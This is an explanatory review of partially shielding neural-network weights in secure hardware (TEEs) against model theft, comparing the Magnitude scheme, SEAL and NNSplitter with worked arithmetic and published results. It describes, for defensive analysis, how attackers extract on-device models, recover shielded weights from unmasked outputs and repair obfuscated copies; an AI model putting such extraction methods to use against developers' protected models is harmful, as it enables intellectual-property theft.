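# Shielding individual high-importance weights of a neural network in secure hardware

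## Background: exposed models, secure hardware and importance scores

A neural network consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights and is the expensive part of building a network, so anyone who obtains the weights and the recipe has the model without having to train it. Many companies now ship their networks to the customer's phone, camera or car instead of answering requests from a server. This cuts delay and keeps the customer's data on the device, but it also gives the customer a copy of the weights. Weight shielding protects such a model by keeping a small number of individually chosen weights inside a protected part of the device's processor. The rest stay in ordinary memory, where anyone who controls the device can read them. The defence works only if a thief needs the shielded weights and cannot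 easily replace them.

### How a model leaves a device

Stealing a model from an app can take almost no skill, because an app package is an archive and the model is often a file inside it. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), the first empirical study of model protection on mobile devices, examined 1,468 apps that used machine learning and found that 41% did nothing to protect their models. The researchers still extracted models from 66% of the apps that encrypted or otherwise protected them, using unsophisticated tools.

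That count is six years old and developers' habits may have improved, but the underlying weakness remains. Unless it uses cryptography that is far too slow for a phone, an app has to decrypt its weights before it can compute with them, and they then stay in memory unencrypted. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), a study of a Google component for Android, describes the usual way to extract them. Someone with privileged access attaches an instrumentation tool to the running app, intercepts the function that loads the model, and saves the data that passes through it. Most inference engines are open source, so finding that function is fairly easy.

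Models that belong to the operating system take more effort to extract. Apple devices ship with hundreds of them in an undocumented compiled format. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) reports that extracting them programmatically requires firmware images or a jailbroken device; the study had access to both.

### What secure hardware protects

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a device whose memory and computation are isolated by hardware from everything else, including the operating system. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that most phones contain one and use it for data such as the stored face template that unlocks the screen. On Arm chips the TEE is TrustZone. The processor switches between a "normal world", which runs Android or Linux, and a "secure world", which runs its own small operating system, and a memory controller blocks the normal world from reading secure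 memory. Much of the older research used Intel's SGX, but *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) notes that SGX is now deprecated on end-user devices.

In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026) show how to load a model into the secure world without revealing it to the customer. The developer encrypts the model with a key derived from a secret burned into the chip's fuses, which only the secure world can read. The normal world handles the encrypted file, and the secure world decrypts and runs it. A customer with root access (full administrative control of the operating system) sees the encrypted file go in and the predictions come out.

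The TEE does not hide those predictions, and it may also leak secrets in ways that the literature on partial shielding assumes away. A side-channel attack infers secrets from timing, power use or patterns of memory access. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges such attacks but leaves them out of consideration. Vandenberghe and colleagues also exclude fault injection and invasive physical attacks, and name two recent ones, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that insert hardware between the processor and its memory. *MirageNet* (2026) assumes a perfectly secure TEE. This is a large assumption, because TrustZone does not enforce encryption of its memory, and Abdollahi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attackers have broken into it through software flaws. If an attacker breaks into the TEE, the shielded weights are exposed, whatever rule selected them,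 so every protection figure in this field is valid only if the hardware is secure.

### Why not put the whole model inside?

Running the entire network in the TEE would make the choice of weights irrelevant. Memory and speed are what put researchers off.

Vendors keep the secure world small because it runs with high privilege and every extra feature is another possible target for attackers. *NNSplitter* (2023) puts the space for trusted applications, the programs that run in the secure world, at about 10 MB. This is close to the 11,408 KiB that *DarkneTZ* (2020), an early system for running some layers in TrustZone, measured for its own trusted application. Abdollahi and colleagues give 32 MB for OP-TEE, the open-source secure operating system that most academic prototypes use. In their tests, ResNet18, a small image classifier, takes 44 MB.

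These limits depend partly on configuration. *Memory-Efficient and Secure DNN Inference on TrustZone-enabled Consumer IoT Devices* (2024) describes enlarging the secure region until it holds a whole network. But whoever builds the device's firmware controls this setting, and third-party app developers cannot change it. A newer board does not necessarily help either. On an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, Vandenberghe and colleagues could not load a 14.9 MiB trusted application containing a small vision model compiled to native code.

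Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work for the often-quoted figure that running a model in a TEE makes it up to 50 times slower. In their own desktop test, moving the whole model from a GeForce GTX 1080 GPU into SGX reduced throughput by a similar factor, from 288.56 to 7.67 for ResNet18 and from 103.10 to 1.55 for VGG16, a larger classifier. But this test compared a GPU outside the TEE with a general-purpose processor inside it. When Vandenberghe and colleagues ran the same WebAssembly build of a vision model on the same processor inside and outside TrustZone, it was 5.61% slower inside. Most of the reported 50-fold slowdown therefore probably comes from losing the GPU.

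In data centres that slowdown has nearly disappeared, because NVIDIA now builds a TEE into its server GPUs. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured throughput losses of 4–8% for language models on the H100. For the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report losses of 1–3% when the software is well configured and 30–40% with stock settings. Both work for Confidential.ai, so an independent check of the lower figure would be useful. These improvements do not extend to customers' phones. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, observe that most TEEs with large secure memory serve cloud processors and do not support phones or laptops. Their results suggest that the slowdown persists on ordinary hardware. Their method takes 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model and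 runs 8 to 9 times faster than inference wholly inside the TEE, which implies that inference wholly inside the TEE takes between 22 and 43 times as long as an unprotected model.

Other recent work on edge devices gets the cost down a long way, with conditions attached:

- Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *TEE-X*, ran a whole vision transformer in TrustZone on a Jetson AGX Xavier. It took 4.43 seconds per image, against 1.02 on the board's GPU. Compressing the model from 83 MB to 3.5 MB and using the processor's vector instructions brought the time to 1.08 seconds and cost 0.8 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, an easy ten-class dataset. On the harder ImageNet a similar compression cost more than three points. A full second is also slow for a GPU on a network of this size, so the baseline may flatter the TEE.
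- Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TZ-LLM*, ran language models of up to 8 billion weights in TrustZone on a Rockchip board, growing the secure memory on demand and letting the secure world borrow the neural accelerator. The first word of output came 5.2–28.3% later than in an optimised unprotected version, and later words came 1.3–4.9% more slowly. With the processor alone, reading a 512-token prompt took 164 seconds.
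- Abdollahi and colleagues tested Arm's successor design, the Confidential Computing Architecture, which places the model in a protected virtual machine. They found at most 22% overhead, but no compatible hardware existed at the time. The figure counts instructions on a simulator, and they call it preliminary.

Wang and colleagues had to write a driver for the secure world and change how the device allocates memory, which a phone maker can do but an app developer cannot. The 50-fold figure is therefore out of date for what the hardware permits, but it is still roughly right for app developers who can't modify the phone. Partial shielding is now mainly for them.

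### The goal, the attacker and the two baselines

Partial shielding is meant to provide most of the security of a fully shielded model while the GPU does most of the computation. Zhang and colleagues define the aim as reducing an attacker who can read weights to one who can only submit inputs and see predicted labels. They assume that the device returns only a label, such as "cat", without the model's confidence. They checked this assumption by inspecting 24 popular Android apps, all of which returned only the label.

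This literature assumes an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE and can therefore read the exposed weights exactly. He also knows how the defence works, an assumption that Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) state explicitly in *TensorShield*, on the principle that a defence should not depend on its own secrecy. He can download a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture, often the one the developer fine-tuned to make the private model, called the victim. He can also query the victim with his own inputs and record the labels it returns, which gives him a small labelled dataset. Zhang and colleagues limit this dataset to less than 1% of the size of the victim's training set. For CIFAR-100, a standard collection with 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes, that means fewer than 500 queries.

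With these he builds a surrogate model. He starts from the public model and overwrites its weights with the victim's wherever those are exposed. The gaps keep their public values:

```
start_i = victim_i   if weight i is exposed
start_i = public_i   if weight i is shielded
```

The attacker then trains the resulting model on the labels he collected. The defences work only if this training recovers neither the missing weights nor the function they served, and that has to be tested by experiment.

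Model-stealing accuracy is the share of test examples from the victim's task that the finished surrogate classifies correctly, so lower accuracy means better protection. In the no-shield baseline, every weight is exposed, and the attacker copies the victim and gets its full accuracy. In the black-box baseline, the whole model sits in the TEE, and the attacker has only the public model and a few hundred labels to start from. A partial defence can at best match the black-box baseline, unless it also degrades the labels.

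For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues measured 81.63% without shielding and 15.41% in the black-box case. For the same network on UTKFace, a set of face photographs with only a few classes, the figures were 90.78% and 45.41%. Researchers often report results as multiples of the black-box figure, but by that measure total theft is 5.3 times the baseline on CIFAR-100 and only twice the baseline on UTKFace. The black-box figure also depends on the cap on queries. Mao and colleagues allow their attacker unlimited queries, which seems closer to the position of someone who owns the device, unless the protected software enforces a usage limit like the one Abdollahi and colleagues describe.

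### Three ways to score a weight

If the TEE has room for only a few weights, the developer needs a rule for choosing them. An importance score assigns a number to each weight w, and the developer shields the weights with the highest scores. Two of the three basic scores use the loss L, which measures how wrong the network's answers are on a set of examples, and its gradient ∂L/∂w, the rate at which L changes with w.

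*Magnitude* is a weight's absolute value, |w|, so computing it requires no data. The Magnitude scheme, a 2022 defence by Hou and colleagues, uses this score.

*Gradient* is |∂L/∂w|. It is large where a small change in the weight would cause a relatively large change in the loss, and it does not include the weight's own magnitude.

*First-order sensitivity* is |w · ∂L/∂w|. It estimates what would happen if the weight vanished. Setting w to zero is a move of −w, and a straight-line approximation of the loss gives

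```
L(0) − L(w) ≈ −w · ∂L/∂w
```

so the absolute value of the product is the approximate size of the change.

The scores can disagree completely. Take three weights of 0.80, 0.10 and −0.30, with gradients of 0.01, 0.50 and 0.20.

| Weight | Gradient | Magnitude | Gradient score | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.01 | **0.80** | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | **0.50** | 0.050 |
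| −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | **0.060** |

If only one weight can be shielded, each rule selects a different one. The first weight ranks highest by magnitude but lowest by sensitivity, because changing it hardly affects the loss.

Sensitivity can also mislead. The straight-line estimate is reliable only for small changes, and taking a weight from 0.80 to zero is not a small change, so the first weight's true effect may be much larger than 0.008. Gradients are also harder to use in a finished model, because training stops roughly where they average out to zero, and what remains depends heavily on which examples the developer uses to compute them. One way around this is to add up contributions during training, when the gradients are still large. The score that Sun and colleagues start from does this, using each step's change in the weight in place of the weight itself.

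All three scores share a deeper problem, which is that they measure only the victim model, either by how large its weights are or by how much its loss would rise if they changed. A thief who lacks a weight can fill it in with the public model's value instead of zero, and can then train the model. Suppose the public model has −0.29 where the victim has −0.30. By the same straight-line estimate, shielding that weight raises the thief's loss by about 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002 before any training, although the weight tops the sensitivity ranking at 0.060. Sun and colleagues raise the same worry about whole tensors (the blocks of weights that make up a layer), some of which matter greatly to the victim but are easy for an attacker to retrain. The case for shielding selected weights depends on how closely a weight's importance to the victim matches the difficulty its absence causes a thief, and the two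 may be quite different.

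## The case for shielding the largest weights

Magnitude is the crudest of the three scores because it ignores how the network uses a weight, but it takes the least computation. The case for shielding the largest weights rests on this advantage and on evidence from pruning, which means deleting weights from a trained network to make it smaller and faster.

### The argument from pruning

An image classifier mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products. For inputs of similar size, a weight of 0.8 changes the sum about eighty times as much as a weight of 0.01. Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators*, apply this reasoning to groups of weights. A group whose absolute values have a small sum tends to produce weak outputs, so it affects the network's answer less. They cite pruning studies in which researchers deleted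 such groups and recovered the original accuracy by retraining the remaining weights. They infer that small weights matter little to a model's security and can stay exposed.

Hou and colleagues built the Magnitude scheme on a similar idea. According to *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the scheme rests on the observation that a model gets much worse when noise alters a few of its weights. If that is right, a thief who reads 99% of the weights may still have a model that hardly works.

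The largest weights are easy to select. The developer sorts the weights of a finished model by absolute value and takes the top of the list. This works on any architecture and needs neither retraining nor the training data, which the developer may no longer have. More principled scores can take too much computation to calculate well. *SelTZ* (2024), a later scheme for TrustZone that can also select weights by absolute value, compared this rule with the Shapley value, which averages a weight's contribution over all possible combinations of the other weights. Calculating the Shapley value exactly is infeasible, so the researchers estimated it from random samples. Absolute value worked on AlexNet, VGG-7 and ResNet-20, but the Shapley estimate worked only on AlexNet, a fairly shallow classifier. On the other two, which are more complex, 100 samples were too few to give useful protection, however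 many weights the TEE held.

The pruning evidence doesn't quite establish that the defence will work. Pruning experiments show that a network's large weights are enough once the small ones are removed and the network is retrained. The defence works only if retraining can't make up for the loss of the large weights. These can both be true, but the first doesn't imply the second, because a network with plenty of redundancy might recover from either loss. The thief can also retrain the network, but he has less data to do it with, and the defence depends heavily on that shortage.

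A weight's magnitude also depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Many networks pass each sum through ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. In such a network, doubling every weight leading into a unit and halving every weight leading out of it changes the ranking by magnitude but not the network's answers. Ranking weights within each layer, as Zuo and colleagues do, removes differences in scale between layers but not between units in the same layer.

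### How the Magnitude scheme splits a layer

As Zhang and colleagues describe the scheme, the TEE holds the network's ReLU layers and the 1% of weights with the largest magnitudes, and the GPU holds the rest. Hou and colleagues recommend the 1% setting.

The split is possible because multiplying by a weight matrix is a linear operation. Let W be a layer's weight matrix and x its input. Write W as the sum of a sparse matrix S, which contains the largest weights and zeros everywhere else, and a remainder R, which has zeros where the largest weights were:

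```
W   = R + S
W·x = R·x + S·x
```

The GPU computes R·x and the TEE computes S·x. The TEE adds the two products, applies ReLU, and uses the result as the input to the next layer. *SelTZ* describes the same arithmetic for convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image.

Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs, and shield its two largest weights, 0.9 and −1.1:

```
W = [ 0.90   0.10  -0.20 ]        x = [ 2, 1, 3 ]
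    [ 0.05  -1.10   0.30 ]

GPU:   R·x = [ -0.5,  1.0 ]
TEE:   S·x = [  1.8, -1.1 ]
Sum:         [  1.3, -0.1 ]
ReLU:        [  1.3,  0   ]
```

A thief who runs only the exposed weights gets [−0.5, 1.0], which ReLU turns into [0, 1.0]. The wrong output is active, and the error passes into every later layer.

ReLU has to come after the addition, because applying it to each part separately would give [1.8, 1.0] instead. Since the TEE does the adding, it makes sense for ReLU to run there too. But the results can still leak the shielded weights. Suppose the TEE returned [1.3, 0] to the GPU in the clear. The attacker knows x and can compute R·x, so he subtracts −0.5 from 1.3 and gets 1.8. The first row of R has one gap, where the input was 2, so the missing weight is 1.8 / 2 = 0.9. Rows with more gaps only require more inputs. As Li and colleagues explain, an attacker who sees the inputs and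 outputs of a shielded linear layer can collect input-output pairs and solve for its weights.

The TEE therefore has to mask everything it sends out. Li and colleagues report that the Magnitude scheme uses a one-time pad, a random vector p that the TEE adds to the input and never uses again:

```
GPU receives    x + p
GPU returns     R·(x + p) = R·x + R·p
TEE subtracts   R·p
```

With a fresh pad each time, the attacker learns nothing about x from the masked input. But computing R·p takes as much computation as running the layer itself, so either the TEE computes it in advance, while the device is idle, or the model's owner computes it on a server and sends the result. Li and colleagues list this precomputation as the scheme's main limitation. Every prediction uses up one pad per layer, so a busy device could run out and have to wait for more.

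### What scattered weights cost

The shielded weights take up little memory. ResNet18 has about 11.17 million weights, and 1% of them is 111,700. For each one, the TEE has to store a 4-byte value and a 3-byte position, since two bytes can number only 65,536 positions and three can number 16.8 million. The total is 781,900 bytes, or about 0.78 MB, compared with nearly 45 MB for the whole network. *NNSplitter* gives 10 MB as the space for trusted applications. At 7 bytes per weight, that would hold about 13% of the weights if the TEE needed the space for nothing else.

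The TEE also needs room for the values that pass between layers, because the additions and ReLU happen inside it. For a photograph 224 pixels square, the first layer of VGG-16 produces 224 × 224 × 64 values. At 4 bytes each, they take up 12.8 MB, sixteen times the storage for ResNet18's shielded weights. That is more than the whole 10 MB, so the TEE would have to process the layer in pieces. Smaller networks are easier to fit. The prototype in *SelTZ* needed between 0.39 and 2.80 MB of secure memory for its three test networks, 50–71% less than DarkneTZ, mainly because it reserved only enough space for the largest layer instead of for all the protected layers together.

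The TEE's share of the arithmetic also looks small if it holds few of the weights. Within a convolution, every weight is used in about the same number of multiplications, so a TEE that holds 1% of each layer's weights does about 1% of the multiplications. According to earlier work cited by Zhang and colleagues, computation is about 30 times slower in a TEE than on a GPU. At that rate, the TEE would need 30% of the time the GPU takes to run the entire network, and the two can work at the same time. If the TEE held 10% of the weights, it would need three times as long as the GPU takes to run the entire network.

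These estimates assume that the TEE handles scattered weights as efficiently as neighbouring ones. Processors are fastest when they read consecutive numbers from memory, and the vector instructions that *SelTZ* uses on Arm chips load four at once. Scattered weights leave the developer with two unattractive ways to store them:

- As a compact list. For each weight, the processor has to look up a position and fetch the matching input from wherever it happens to be, so it makes poor use of vector instructions.
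- As a full-sized matrix padded with zeros. The processor can then read straight through, but the memory saving disappears. Each of ResNet18's largest layers has 2.36 million weights. One per cent of them takes 0.17 MB as a list, and the padded matrix takes 9.4 MB.

*SelTZ* pads with zeros and skips any block that contains only zeros. This helps only when shielded weights are rare. If they are scattered at random, a block of four contains at least one of them 3.9% of the time when the TEE holds 1% of the layer's weights. When it holds 10%, that rises to 34%, so the TEE does about a third of the layer's work for a tenth of its weights. The GPU's work doesn't shrink either, because it multiplies by all of R, which is still 99% full when the TEE holds 1%.

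Shielding a whole layer avoids most of these problems. The layer's weights lie next to each other in memory, so they need no list of positions. If it is the last layer, data cross into the TEE only once, whereas under the Magnitude scheme they cross at every layer. Zuo and colleagues count 17 convolutions and a final classification layer in ResNet18, so the Magnitude scheme needs about 18 round trips per image, each with its own masking, copying and synchronisation.

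The timings in *SelTZ*, from a Raspberry Pi 3B, suggest that such fixed costs can matter more than the number of shielded weights:

| Network | TEE holds 10% | TEE holds 90% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8.86 s | 12.36 s | 40% |
| VGG-7 | 21.41 ms | 22.63 ms | 6% |
| ResNet-20 | 40.70 s | 43.22 s | 6% |

Shielding nine times as many weights made little difference to the running time of two of the three networks. This is indirect evidence about the Magnitude scheme, because *SelTZ* uses no one-time pads. Where a ReLU output feeds straight into another convolution, *SelTZ* also runs that whole convolution in the TEE, so some layers are never split. The prototype divides the work between two parts of the same processor and uses no GPU. Still, the figures suggest that cutting the shielded share from 10% to 1% would save less time than a developer might hope.

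A defender can reduce the irregularity by shielding weights in regular groups, such as rows or small blocks, and ranking the groups by their total magnitude. However, each group then includes some small weights that would otherwise stay outside the TEE.

### How large a share has to be hidden

Hou and colleagues found in tests that their scheme protected the model against an attacker who retrains a copy from the exposed weights. Zhang and colleagues call this attacker naive because he had no pre-trained public model or public data to start with. Their later tests showed that an attacker with a public model does far better.

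Zuo and colleagues test the same basic idea in more detail, on different hardware. Their attacker taps the wires between an accelerator chip and its memory, and their defence, SEAL, encrypts data before it leaves the chip. The chip takes the place of the TEE, and the developer again has to choose what to protect. In their simulations, encrypting everything slowed matrix multiplication on a GPU by 45–54%, because a typical encryption engine handles about 8 GB of data per second while the memory connection carries at least 160 GB.

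SEAL ranks rows of weights by the sum of their absolute values (the ℓ1 norm). A row contains all the weights in a layer that act on one input channel, which is one of the stacked images that a convolution takes in. Within each layer, SEAL encrypts the rows with the largest sums and the input channels they act on. Encrypted weights therefore multiply only encrypted inputs, so the attacker cannot solve for them as in the example above. Because the attacker knows the network's inputs and outputs, SEAL completely encrypts the first two convolutions, the last convolution and the final classification layers.

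The researchers trained VGG-16, ResNet18 and ResNet34 on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10. The attacker had 5,000 other images, generated 40,000 more by altering them, and obtained labels by querying the victim model. The attacker copied the exposed weights into a new model, set the missing weights to random values, and trained only those.

The attacker's copy reached about 94% accuracy with nothing encrypted and 75% with everything encrypted (the black-box case). Encrypting the top 20% of rows lowered the average to 80%, closing about three-quarters of that gap. From 40% upwards, the copy was almost as accurate as in the black-box case. The researchers also used the copies to craft adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make the victim network give a chosen wrong answer. They settled on encrypting 50% of rows because that was the level needed to reduce the success rate of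 these examples to the black-box level of about 20%. In simulation, this reduced the accelerator's speed by 5–7%.

SEAL encrypts half the weights, far more than 1%. This is practical because its chip decrypts data at high speed and then computes with them normally. Shielding half the weights in a phone's TEE would defeat the purpose of partial shielding. Half of ResNet18 would take up about 22 MB, even without a list of positions, and by the 30-fold estimate its share of the arithmetic would take 15 times as long as the whole network takes on a GPU.

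The two shares are hard to compare directly because the experiments differ in more than the unit of selection. Zuo and colleagues' attacker had about as many labelled images as the victim's training set, whereas Zhang and colleagues allowed theirs less than 1% of that number. This is why the black-box accuracy in Zuo and colleagues' experiment is as high as 75%. Zhang and colleagues measured 19.88% for ResNet18 on the same dataset, even though their attacker started from a public model. An attacker with more labelled images can repair more damage, so a defender would expect to have to hide more of the model.

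In other respects this attacker was weak. He filled the gaps with random numbers rather than a public model's weights, and he kept the exposed weights fixed during training. Keeping them fixed seems to have hurt him. At 50% encryption and above, some of his copies were worse than the black-box copy at producing adversarial examples, and Zuo and colleagues suggest that the fixed weights interfered with training. A partial defence can at best match the black-box baseline, so any result below it means that he used the exposed weights badly. The 40% threshold is therefore probably too low for a more capable attacker, at least one with this many labels.

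When rows are selected by magnitude, the attacker also knows that every hidden row has a larger sum than any visible row in the same layer. Zuo and colleagues added this constraint to the attack and found that it did not help, apparently because it interfered with training.

They do not report what happens if the developer encrypts the same share of rows chosen at random, so it is unclear how much of the protection comes from choosing large weights and how much from hiding a lot of them. A more recent encryption scheme, *TT-SEAL* (2026), applies to networks that the developer has compressed into chains of small blocks. It scores each block directly by its effect on security, then searches for the smallest set to encrypt that meets a chosen target.

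*SelTZ* does include a random comparison, but for membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a particular example was in the training data. A success rate of 50% is no better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, the attack succeeded 91.0–94.8% of the time against unprotected networks. Shielding weights by absolute value brought this close to 50%, more consistently across the three networks than shielding blocks did. On a reduced version of ImageNet, grouped selection was better than absolute value when the TEE held only a small share of the weights. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, shielding a random 10% of the weights reduced the attack to guessing. The researchers suggest that this network's layer-skipping connections spread sensitive information more evenly across its weights. *SelTZ* also keeps ReLU outputs, which the attack normally reads, inside the TEE, so some of the protection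 may not depend on which weights are shielded.

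## The case for corrupting a few weights and hiding the correction: NNSplitter

Under the Magnitude scheme, a thief can see which weights he lacks because the exposed matrix has zeros in their places. A developer can make the thief's task harder by using plausible wrong values instead of zeros. The thief then has a complete network that gives wrong answers, and he has to work out which weights to distrust. *NNSplitter*, published at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2023, does this to a few hundred weights. The altered copy, called the obfuscated model, sits in ordinary memory, while the TEE holds the model secrets, which are the data needed to undo the changes.

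Degrading a network takes far fewer weights if they are corrupted rather than removed. A removed weight only stops contributing to the output, while a corrupted one can add a large error. For ResNet18, NNSplitter changes 275 weights, whereas the Magnitude scheme removes 1% of the weights, or 111,700.

### Which weights change

NNSplitter first limits the weights it may change to those near a constant c, within a small tolerance ε:

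```
M(w) = 1   if |w − c| ≤ ε     (may change)
M(w) = 0   otherwise          (stays as it is)
```

The developer sets c to the average of the layers' median weights. Trained weights cluster around zero, so c is close to zero too. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, c is −0.0012 and the tolerance ε is 0.00008, so only weights between −0.00128 and −0.00112 may change. The tolerance has to be small enough that the network keeps its accuracy when c replaces the weights in this range.

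NNSplitter also confines the changes to a few filters. A filter is the set of weights that produces one output channel of a layer, and some filters affect the network's answers much more than others. NNSplitter searches for the filters where changes do the most damage.

NNSplitter changes weights that are almost zero, inside filters that are important. The Magnitude scheme would rank these weights near the bottom, and someone pruning the network would delete them early. *MirageNet* is therefore misleading when it groups NNSplitter with the Magnitude scheme as defences that target the most "important" weights.

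A weight can be nearly useless at its original value and still be a good one to corrupt. By the straight-line approximation used for the importance scores, adding a small amount δ to a weight changes the loss by about

```
δ · ∂L/∂w
```

In this expression, the damage depends on the gradient and the size of the change, and the original value of w does not appear. A weight near zero can be changed by a large amount in either direction.

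### How the search finds the changes

Let W be the network's weights and ΔW the changes, which are zero wherever the mask or the choice of filters forbids a change. NNSplitter looks for the changes that solve

```
minimise     −L(W + ΔW) + λ·‖ΔW‖₀
subject to   α·min(W) ≤ w + Δw ≤ β·max(W)   for every weight
```

L is the classification loss, so minimising −L makes the network as wrong as possible. The ℓ0 term ‖ΔW‖₀ counts the changed weights, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Without this term, nothing would limit the search to a few hundred changes.

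The constraint makes the changed weights harder to spot. With α and β both set to 0.95, no changed weight can exceed 95% of the network's largest weight or fall below 95% of its most negative one. Earlier work on sabotaging networks often used very large values, which a simple range check would catch.

The filters still have to come from somewhere. Choosing one filter from each of ResNet18's 17 main convolutions already allows 2^126 combinations, so NNSplitter trains a second, smaller network to choose them. This network, the controller, learns by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a numerical reward:

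1. The controller proposes one or more filters in each layer.
2. The optimiser adjusts the permitted weights in those filters to raise the loss.
3. The developer measures the damaged network's accuracy on held-out images. The reward is the negative of this accuracy.
4. An algorithm called REINFORCE makes the controller more likely to repeat choices that earned more than the recent average reward, and less likely to repeat the others.

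The loop ends when accuracy stops falling. The developer does not need to retrain the victim model but does need labelled data, which the Magnitude scheme does not require.

### How the TEE undoes the damage

The GPU runs the obfuscated model layer by layer. In each affected layer, a few output channels come out wrong, and the TEE corrects those channels before the next layer uses them. Multiplication by weights is linear, so the TEE can make the correction by adding a term for each changed weight w′ that multiplies an input x:

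```
correction = (c − w′) · x
```

Take a filter with four weights, whose third weight NNSplitter has changed from −0.00115 to 0.285:

```
x             = [ 1,     2,     3,        1    ]
true filter   = [ 0.30, -0.20, -0.00115,  0.25 ]   output 0.14655
exposed copy  = [ 0.30, -0.20,  0.285,    0.25 ]   output 1.005

TEE adds (-0.0012 - 0.285) · 3 = -0.8586           output 0.1464
```

The thief's output is almost seven times too large. The legitimate user's output differs from the true one by 0.00015, because c replaces the exact original weight. Such errors are too small to matter in practice. In the published tests, they lowered accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, from 68.28% to 68.27% for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 and from 74.29% to 74.28% for MobileNet-v2.

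In a convolution, each weight multiplies a whole channel of the image, so the TEE has to repeat this small calculation at every position. For 275 weights and channels of at most 32 × 32 values, that is at most 281,600 multiplications per image, compared with 37.7 million for one of ResNet18's early layers.

The arithmetic takes little compute, but the changes are spread over many layers, so data have to pass between the GPU and the TEE many times. The TEE also has to mask what it returns, as it does under the Magnitude scheme. Otherwise, an attacker could compare the corrected channels with the GPU's own output and see which ones had changed. NNSplitter relies on an earlier system, ShadowNet, for the TEE implementation and reports no running times, so its overhead is unclear.

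### What a few hundred changes do

For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, 275 changes among 11.17 million weights reduced accuracy from 93.07% to 10.00%, which is what guessing achieves with ten classes. The designers also applied the same optimisation to 275 weights at random positions, and accuracy fell only to 91.35%. They tested nine combinations of network and dataset in all, of which these five show the range:

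| Dataset | Network | Weights changed | Total weights | Original accuracy | After NNSplitter | Same number at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | VGG-11 | 313 | 28.14 million | 93.73% | 10.00% | 92.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 275 | 11.17 million | 93.07% | 10.00% | 91.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet-v2 | 835 | 2.24 million | 93.91% | 10.48% | 78.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 96 | 0.28 million | 68.28% | 1.31% | 56.35% |
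| CIFAR-100 | MobileNet-v2 | 447 | 2.25 million | 74.29% | 1.00% | 50.92% |

Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Random changes lowered accuracy more in the smaller networks, but it always stayed well above the level of guessing.

An ablation, a test that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes, helps explain why the scheme works. The designers kept the mask and the optimiser but chose the filters at random. Accuracy could still fall to the level of guessing, but only by changing 26% to 125% more weights. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the increase was 81%, from 275 weights to about 499.

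The controller helps but isn't essential, since changing weights in randomly chosen filters also worked, with roughly twice as many changes. Changing random weights across the whole network hardly worked at all, probably because the changes were too spread out. When many changed weights feed the same output channel, their errors can add up. About three-quarters of ResNet18's weights are in its last four main convolutions, which have 2,048 filters between them. Most of 275 random changes would land there, usually in different filters, and each would be one wrong term in a sum of thousands.

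Bai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom*, re-tested NNSplitter while developing a rival defence. Their results agree with the published ones for ResNet18 and VGG-16 on the two CIFAR datasets, where accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 84.13% to 59.30%. On STL-10, which has ten classes, all three networks kept between 22% and 26% accuracy, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Bai and colleagues had little reason to tune a competing method carefully, and they do not report how many weights they changed. Still, NNSplitter may need adjusting for each network to reach the published level.

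### Why a useless copy might be enough

NNSplitter aims to make a stolen model useless to the thief by reducing its predictions to random guesses. A watermark helps an owner prove theft afterwards, but the stolen copy still works, so the thief still has a motive. NNSplitter assumes that the thief has little training data, since someone with plenty could train a competing model and would have less reason to steal one.

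The second argument for NNSplitter is convenience. Some earlier defences required special hardware or had to be part of the network's training from the start. NNSplitter works on finished models, and the paper demonstrates this by applying the scheme to downloaded networks that other people had trained, unchanged.

The scheme also takes up almost no secure memory. At 3 bytes (24 bits) per position, the secrets for ResNet18's 275 changes are

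```
275 positions × 3 bytes   = 825 bytes
the constant c            =   4 bytes
total                     = 829 bytes
```

The Magnitude scheme's secrets for the same network take up over 900 times as much space as NNSplitter's. One TEE could hold the secrets of many models protected by NNSplitter.

The argument about motive is weaker than the accuracy figures suggest. The 10% accuracy is for a copy that the thief has not tried to repair. More than 99.99% of its weights are correct, so it may be worth repairing. NNSplitter reports that its model withstands both fine-tuning on limited data and the clipping of extreme weights. The case for the method depends on whether this holds against stronger attackers.

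### Hiding positions instead of values

To undo a change, a thief needs to know which weight was changed and its original value. Under the Magnitude scheme, he can see the positions, but the TEE protects the values. NNSplitter hides the positions but reveals most of the information about the values, because every changed weight was originally within ε of c.

The constant c is barely a secret either, because the attacker knows the method and can average the medians of the layers in the exposed copy. Changing 275 of 11.17 million weights hardly moves the result. He could also set every changed weight to zero, which for ResNet18 would leave an error of at most 0.00128 in each. An attacker who finds the positions of the changed weights therefore has practically the whole model. *MirageNet* makes the same criticism and points to later work that looks for the altered weights in a sorted list of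 all the weights.

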